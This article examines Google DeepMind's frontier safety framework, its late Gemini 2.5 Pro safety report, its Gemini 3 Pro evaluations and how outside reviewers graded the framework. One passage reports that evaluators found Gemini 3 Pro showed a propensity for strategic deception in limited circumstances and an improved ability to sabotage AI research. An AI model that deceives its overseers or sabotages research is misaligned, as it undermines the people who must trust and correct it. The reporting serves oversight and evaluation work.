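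The defenders are right about the wording, and the date alone does not establish a breach. But the critics better explain the promise's purpose. A safety report lets outsiders judge whether a release was reasonable, and it is much less useful once everyone has the model. The delay was not unusual for the industry. TIME noted that OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish the safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the campaign had picked Google because of its proximity, since Google DeepMind is based in London.

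### Did Google owe the British government early access?

The late delivery to UK AISI drew much of the criticism, partly because the institute exists in large part to test models before release, and Google had given it earlier generations of Gemini. But the pledge does not entitle the British government to a model. Google's home government is that of the United States, and paragraph I covers other official bodies only if a company's own government deems them appropriate. Even then, the wording is only that the company "should" consider their results.

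What Google shared with the US government is more relevant under the pledge. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google did not answer when Fortune asked about the US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of UK AISI. The testers Google named to TIME in August did not include a US government body. Google may have shared details with its home government privately, as paragraph VII envisages, but it has not said publicly whether it did.

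### What changed with later models

Google published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on time, in November 2025. Willison (2025) listed it among the documents released on launch day, and the newsletter thezvi noted that safety results accompanied the launch this time, instead of following a month later. Google also published a separate report on its tests under the framework, which is far more detailed than the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

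Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL. The report also gives the history of alerts in the two areas where earlier models had come closest:

| Model | Cyberattacks | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | No alert reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Alert threshold reached; Google at first could not rule out the CCL, then did |
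| Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | No alert under the revised framework |

The cyber result shows how Google handles an alert. Its testers give the model hacking challenges and count one as solved if any of many attempts succeeds (75 attempts for Gemini 3 Pro). Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the older set, each of which tests a single skill, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. This put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold. Google then tested it on a new set of 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks, and it completed none. That is decent evidence that the model was still short of the CCL, although Google called the results preliminary and gave few details of the new set.

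Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN alert that Deep Think had, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google attributes this to version 3.0 of the framework, under which it assesses the additional harm to expect in the real world and no longer looks mainly at capability. There is a case for that, since good scores on biology questions do not make someone able to carry out an attack. But the alert went away at least partly because Google changed the standard, and the final decision is a holistic judgement by experts that outsiders cannot repeat. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

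Google writes that outside testers' findings informed its decision on the CCLs, so they must have taken part before the launch. They tested a similar, earlier version of the model. Google also reported unfavorable findings. One group of testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Others found that the model was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. Google's own experts judged that severe harm from deception was very unlikely because the model did poorly on tests of stealth and awareness of its situation.

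The report refers to these groups only as "third party evaluator(s)". thezvi found it hard to see why Google would not name them. On 11 December Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Google's models, "including Gemini 3", but did not say what each had tested or when. In the same post they announced a wider agreement with UK AISI, under which Google DeepMind will share models, data and ideas for joint research. They said the institute had been a partner in testing Google's most capable models since November 2023, but did not say whether it had access to Gemini 3 before release.

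This is partial progress on the letter's demands. Since version 3.0, published less than four weeks after the letter, the rule on safety cases has covered all external deployments, which the glossary in version 3.1 defines as releases to anyone outside Google. The rule therefore now covers public "experimental" models. Google has not said that the letter prompted the change. The framework still has no timeline for safety reports, and Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro does not identify the testers or give the dates of their work.

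Google has kept up detailed reporting for its most powerful model, publishing a safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

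## How outside reviewers graded the framework

Some reviewers checked Google's framework against the Seoul pledge, which mainly requires companies to have certain things, such as thresholds and a procedure for models that reach them. Others assessed how precise and binding the framework is, using standards from industries such as aviation or from other AI companies' frameworks.

### Reviews based on the pledge

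The first review appeared on the day Google signed the commitments. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) noted which companies already complied with each of the commitments' eight paragraphs. He wrote from memory, used only public information and invited corrections. He was judging version 1.0 of Google's framework, which was four days old, and Google had almost nine months left to improve it.

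On paragraph I, he thought Google was doing good risk assessment for dangerous capabilities. But he wrote that Google only "aims" to repeat its assessments regularly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to doing so. He was also unimpressed by the early access to Gemini that Google had given UK AISI, because the institute received only a model trained to be harmless, with its safety filters on. With such a model, testers can check the safeguards, but they cannot easily find out what the model could do if someone removed them.

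He credited Google with setting thresholds and briefly explaining them, as paragraph II requires, but noted that it had not yet tied them to particular test results. On paragraphs III and IV, he found little more than a promise to make a plan once warning signs appeared. Anthropic, by comparison, had committed to pausing if the safeguards it had specified in advance were not ready. He left paragraphs V and VI ungraded as "too meta to evaluate". On paragraph VIII, he found that no company had explicitly explained the role of outsiders, and that Google was still "exploring" whom to alert when a model reached a threshold.

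Stein-Perlman called the framework "weak and unambitious" overall. Though his notes were quick, he identified the right problems. Version 2.0 partly filled the gap on safeguards but still lacked a firm promise to stop development. He also warned that a check of this kind leaves out where a company sets its thresholds and whether its safeguards are good enough, both of which are crucial.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* applies a much lower standard, listing companies that have published a framework. Google is one of the twelve listed. Ten of the twelve were among the sixteen original signatories, while Magic and Nvidia joined later. The other eight of the twenty signatories had not clearly delivered a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices,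 and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR adds that listing a document does not mean endorsing it, so Google's inclusion shows only that it published a framework.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the content too. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, published the group's report card, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, as the deadline arrived, when version 2.0 of Google's framework was in force. The group checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had fulfilled every component of the pledge. It also gave letter grades, which Johnston described as "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments and, where there was evidence, on how well companies had carried them out.

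Ten of the sixteen companies fell short on at least one component, and six got an F. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-, so Google got a B- or lower. In its announcement of the results, The Midas Project named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten but did not say whether Google was one of them or what grade it got. It mentioned Google only as one of several companies whose policies address serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive alignment. Its main criticism, which applied to all the companies, was that their thresholds were vague and left out too much.

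These figures also mean that six companies fulfilled every component, but none of them scored above a B-. Even a grader who started from the pledge did not think fulfilling it was enough for a good framework.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, applied a far stricter standard. Its December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers version 3.0 of Google's framework and those of eleven other companies. The researchers took their 65 criteria from a risk management scheme that three of them had helped write earlier that year. The scheme adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers describe this benchmark as aspirational.

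Each criterion has a scale from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Scores of 75% and above require substantial detail. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by importance and gave four broad categories equal weight in the total.

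SaferAI gave Google about 21% for risk analysis, a weighted average of its scores on two parts. The first part, weighted at 35%, is risk tolerance, the largest risk a company is willing to accept. Google got 10% for stating its tolerance in words and 0% on each of two criteria for stating it in numbers, an average of about 3.3%. It got 5% for how it set that tolerance. SaferAI weighted these two results at 80% and 20%, which gave Google about 4% for risk tolerance. The second part, weighted at 65%, covers turning a tolerance into thresholds and safeguards, and Google got 30% for it.

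| Category | Google | Median of twelve | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The last column is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. Google came fifth, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%) and Meta (21%).

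Google did best on coverage and security. Its framework was the only one to cover all four risk areas SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also got 75% for linking security levels to its thresholds. It lost marks for discretionary wording, some of it new in version 3.0, and above all for governance. The researchers gave Google 0% on four governance measures because they found no named owner for each risk, no executive risk officer, no risk committee among senior managers and no procedure for handling incidents.

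Google scored lowest on governance, the category where it had the most to copy. Companies can borrow risk committees, risk officers and audits from banking and other industries, and enough of them have done so that their best governance practices combined score 75%. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the combined best practices only 39% for risk analysis, and says this may be because the methods for measuring AI risk and setting limits on it do not exist yet. A defender of Google could argue that nobody yet knows how to manage AI risks as rigorously as airlines manage theirs, but that would not explain its governance score.

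Some of those high governance marks went to G42, an Emirati company. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 with its framework. They also suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Neither point explains Google's lower mark, because its direct competitors Anthropic and OpenAI scored 49% and 35% for governance.

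### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers much more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence ran to 3 June, by which time Google had published version 3.1 of its framework. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains they knew best. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

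Google DeepMind got a C overall, scoring 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4. It came third, after Anthropic (C+, 2.66) and OpenAI (C, 2.28). It also got a C in the December 2025 edition, with 2.08. The decline is too small to mean much, especially since the institute had added two indicators and a new member had joined the panel.

For its safety framework alone, Google also got a C, against a B- for Anthropic and a C+ for OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's own panel did the grading, but the institute took the indicators for this domain from SaferAI and drew on its evidence, so the grade does not independently confirm SaferAI's result. The panel put Google slightly above Meta, which got a C-, whereas Meta had been one point ahead in SaferAI's study. Google had revised its framework in between, and the evidence on Meta may have changed too, so the reversal does not show that either set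 of graders was wrong, but it suggests that small differences in rank deserve little attention.

The institute advises Google to appoint an executive risk officer, commission independent audits and set measurable thresholds. It says it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It also tells Google to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", a criticism consistent with how the framework's sentence about putting development on hold gradually disappeared.

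One of the ten indicators in the index's information-sharing domain covers the Seoul commitments. Google got a B- in that domain, its best grade in the index. But the domain also covers matters such as published system prompts and lobbying on AI laws, so the B- doesn't measure how well Google kept the commitments.

### A review of version 3.1

The most favourable assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, came from a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) writing in a personal capacity. It calls the new version "a meaningful improvement" but gives no score, and mainly compares it with the previous version and other companies' frameworks.

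The reviewer's main reason was the Tracked Capability Levels, which require Google to assess and reduce a risk before it becomes severe. The reviewer wrote that other companies should consider something similar. The reviewer also welcomed the higher security level for misuse risks, at a time when insiders look like a growing threat to AI companies, and praised Google for keeping a single framework, when Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a separate document to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

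Version 3.1 also sets out risk management more clearly, in five steps. Google identifies a risk, assesses it before safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether to accept it. This brings the framework closer to paragraph IV in form, but it still sets no limit on how much remaining risk is acceptable.

The criticisms overlap with those of the two scored reviews. Besides the thin governance section, the reviewer faulted Google for still relying too much on its own judgement. Google says it may involve outsiders "as needed", but does not say when, what they would do or what information they would get. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The reviewer also wanted to know which tests would show that a model had reached the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which they considered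 "arguably the most important" tracked level to get right.

### How the same thresholds can pass and fail

Thresholds are the clearest example of why a framework can satisfy the pledge and still score badly. Google's Critical Capability Levels broadly meet paragraph II because the pledge allows thresholds based on what a model can do.

SaferAI wanted companies to say how much harm they would accept, and how likely it could be, before working out which capabilities could push the risk above that limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one example of such a limit, a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. Google got 10% for this because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it. xAI got 50% because it had named a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google therefore lost marks for omitting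 a figure that the pledge does not require.

That explanation covers only some of the low marks. Google also got just 25% for describing its thresholds in words and 10% for putting numbers on them, because it does not say what counts as, for instance, harm "at severe scale". The pledge itself says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so this weakness counts against Google under both standards. Other criteria can be sorted in the same way:

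| SaferAI's criterion | Google | Best score | What the pledge requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequency of testing | 10% | 100% | Assessment before deployment, but no fixed interval |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | Assigned roles, but no particular post |
| Outside auditors | 10% | 90% | An explanation of whether outsiders check adherence, but no audit |
| A halt when safeguards fall short | 10% | 50% | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds |

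The first three scores relate more to good practice than to the pledge, but the fourth relates directly to paragraph IV. SaferAI's criterion is somewhat broader than that paragraph, since it also covers withdrawing a model already in use. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all scored 50% on it, so Google could have promised more, as these competitors had.

### How far to trust the grades

All of these grades depend on judgement. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They also note that AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, while their own study put Meta slightly ahead of Google. They attribute the difference to what each project counted. Their study looked only at the wording of frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch also considered factors such as safety research and model cards.

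Grading only the text of each framework makes SaferAI's comparison fairer, but it leaves out what companies do. A company can get a high score for a detailed framework it ignores, or a low score despite strong internal practices because its framework is sparse. Google DeepMind's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, could not affect its SaferAI score. The Future of Life Institute does consider conduct, but it relies mostly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

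Some of the graders are also campaigners. The Midas Project exists to pressure AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute's index includes an indicator for whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. This is a reason to look at the arguments behind a grade. That is easier with SaferAI, whose researchers published a reason for every score, than with the index, where panel members' individual grades are confidential.

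The grades also go out of date. SaferAI's 20% is for version 3.0, before Google added the tracked levels, the stronger security standard and the governance section. Competitors' scores are dated too. In February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Parts of SaferAI's summary on Google seem to describe version 2.0. SaferAI praises Google for naming three governance councils and criticises a clause that made Google's safeguards depend on the rest of the industry, but version 3.0 had dropped both the names and the clause. Of the reviewers who gave grades, only the Midas Project judged the version in force at the Paris deadline.
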